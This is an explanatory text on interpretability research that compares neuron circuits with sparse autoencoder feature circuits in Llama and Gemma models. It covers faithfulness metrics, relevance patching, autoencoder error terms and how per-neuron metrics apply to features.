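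### Neuron circuits as sparse as feature circuits

Arora and colleagues made a fairer comparison. They gave Llama 3.1 8B phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". Let $m$ be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the incorrect one. They evaluated a circuit by its *faithfulness*,

$$F = \frac{m(\text{circuit only}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})} ,$$

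where units outside the circuit have their average values, and "nothing" means that every unit does. If $m$ is 4 in the whole model, 0 with every unit averaged and 3.6 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. They also averaged only the units in the circuit and kept the rest, which should bring the same ratio close to 0 if the circuit contains everything relevant.

With units ranked by integrated gradients, circuits of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits of autoencoder features to be equally faithful. The difference disappeared with relevance patching, which changes how the backward pass treats nonlinear steps. SiLU multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1, and relevance patching holds this factor at its current value, so the step becomes linear. In a gated neuron, it gives half of the credit to the gate and half to the linear factor, because otherwise the total credit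 would double each time it passed through a gated block.

Neurons were also competitive with features in two Gemma 2 models. Earlier studies had found a large advantage for features partly because they compared features with coordinates of the block's output instead of with neurons. But these tests all concern subject-verb agreement, and a grammatical rule that applies in so many sentences may be unusually easy to find in a few neurons.

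Arora and colleagues also looked at tasks that require more than grammar. For "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 neurons with high attribution and chose by hand 23 that had meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for producing a capital. Changing a group's activations altered the model's top answer in the expected way for five of the six groups. Changing just one of the capital neurons, in layer 23, switched the model's answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 similar questions.

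A description based on activations can also badly miss a neuron's function. When the model adds two numbers, the attribution of one neuron in layer 21 distinguishes sums that end in 1 from other sums almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. Its automatic description is about the word "and" before lists. The neuron may well respond to both, but the description doesn't indicate its role in arithmetic.

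### What features gain and lose

An autoencoder reproduces a layer's vector only approximately. The autoencoders that Li and Subramani used for Gemma-2-2B left between 6 percent of the variance unexplained, in the first layer, and 53 percent, in a late one. A circuit made of autoencoder features therefore needs an error term that has no interpretation. A neuron basis needs no error term because the neurons together make up the feed-forward block.

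Arora and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. In *feature splitting*, a larger autoencoder divides one feature into several, so the number of units partly reflects the autoencoder size the researcher chose. In *absorption*, a general feature stays inactive in some cases because a more specific feature covers them. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might be inactive on "snake" because the snake feature already includes that information. The S feature would then appear to make an exception for "snake" that the model itself does not make. Researchers also have to train a separate autoencoder for each layer of each model.

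Li and Subramani compared neurons and features directly in Gemma-2-2B on six tasks.

| | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring units, share of a typical example's selection | 9.4% | 17.3% |
| Specificity gap, share of original accuracy | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Mean number of recurring units per task | 2,242 | 226 |

Features were slightly more consistent than neurons, but most of the difference came from addition, where the share that recurred was 41 percent for features and 4 percent for neurons. Both were about equally specific to a task.

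The feature circuits are smaller at least partly because of the method. The researchers selected the top 10 percent of all 239,616 neurons, about 24,000 per example. For features, they selected the top 10 percent of only those whose activation differed between the original and altered text, about 1,070 to 3,110 per example. The feature circuits therefore began with roughly 8 to 22 times fewer units. Still, removing features did about as much damage as removing ten times as many neurons, which counts in favour of features.

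However, these features describe the residual stream, which contains everything that earlier attention and feed-forward blocks have added. If the six "an" neurons all write in a similar direction, a single feature could represent their combined output. That feature would describe the result more compactly, but it would not show which neurons produced it or that some of them are redundant.

In the task with two names, removing the 256 recurring features left accuracy at 100 percent, while removing each example's own top 10 percent lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template and that the features that select the name vary between examples.

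### Which metrics apply to features

Most per-neuron formulas only need an activation and an output vector, and an autoencoder feature has both.

| Metric | Use on a feature |
|---|---|
| Class selectivity, lifetime sparseness, entropy, mutual information | Unchanged |
| Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) | Same formula, lower activity threshold |
| Vocabulary-space kurtosis | Unchanged if the output vector is in the residual stream |
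| Contribution and top-k share | Must count the error term as well |
| Cosine between input and output vectors | Misleading |
| Ablation and attribution | Must hold the error term fixed |

The selectivity measures work better on features than on gated neurons in one respect, because a feature's activation is normally zero or positive. But a high value is less informative for a feature, since training forces most features to be inactive on most tokens. A feature will therefore have high lifetime sparseness over tokens whether or not it represents anything coherent. Tang and colleagues' threshold for language specialization required a neuron to be active on about half of the tokens in a language, which would exclude nearly every feature.

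If the autoencoder works on neuron activations instead of the residual stream, a feature's output is a list of neuron activations, and the researcher has to combine those neurons' output vectors before computing vocabulary-space kurtosis. Gerstner and Schütze's classes do not apply to autoencoder features. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input, so a feature's input and output vectors tend to point the same way, and most features would look like enrichment neurons for reasons unrelated to the model.

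Ablation needs the most care, because replacing the layer's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction changes the model's output even before any feature is removed. Li and Subramani therefore computed the reconstruction error on the original input and added it back unchanged while they set chosen features to zero. With this correction, the output matches the original exactly when no feature is removed. However, any part of a concept that the autoencoder failed to capture stays in the error term, so removing a feature can leave some of the concept in place.
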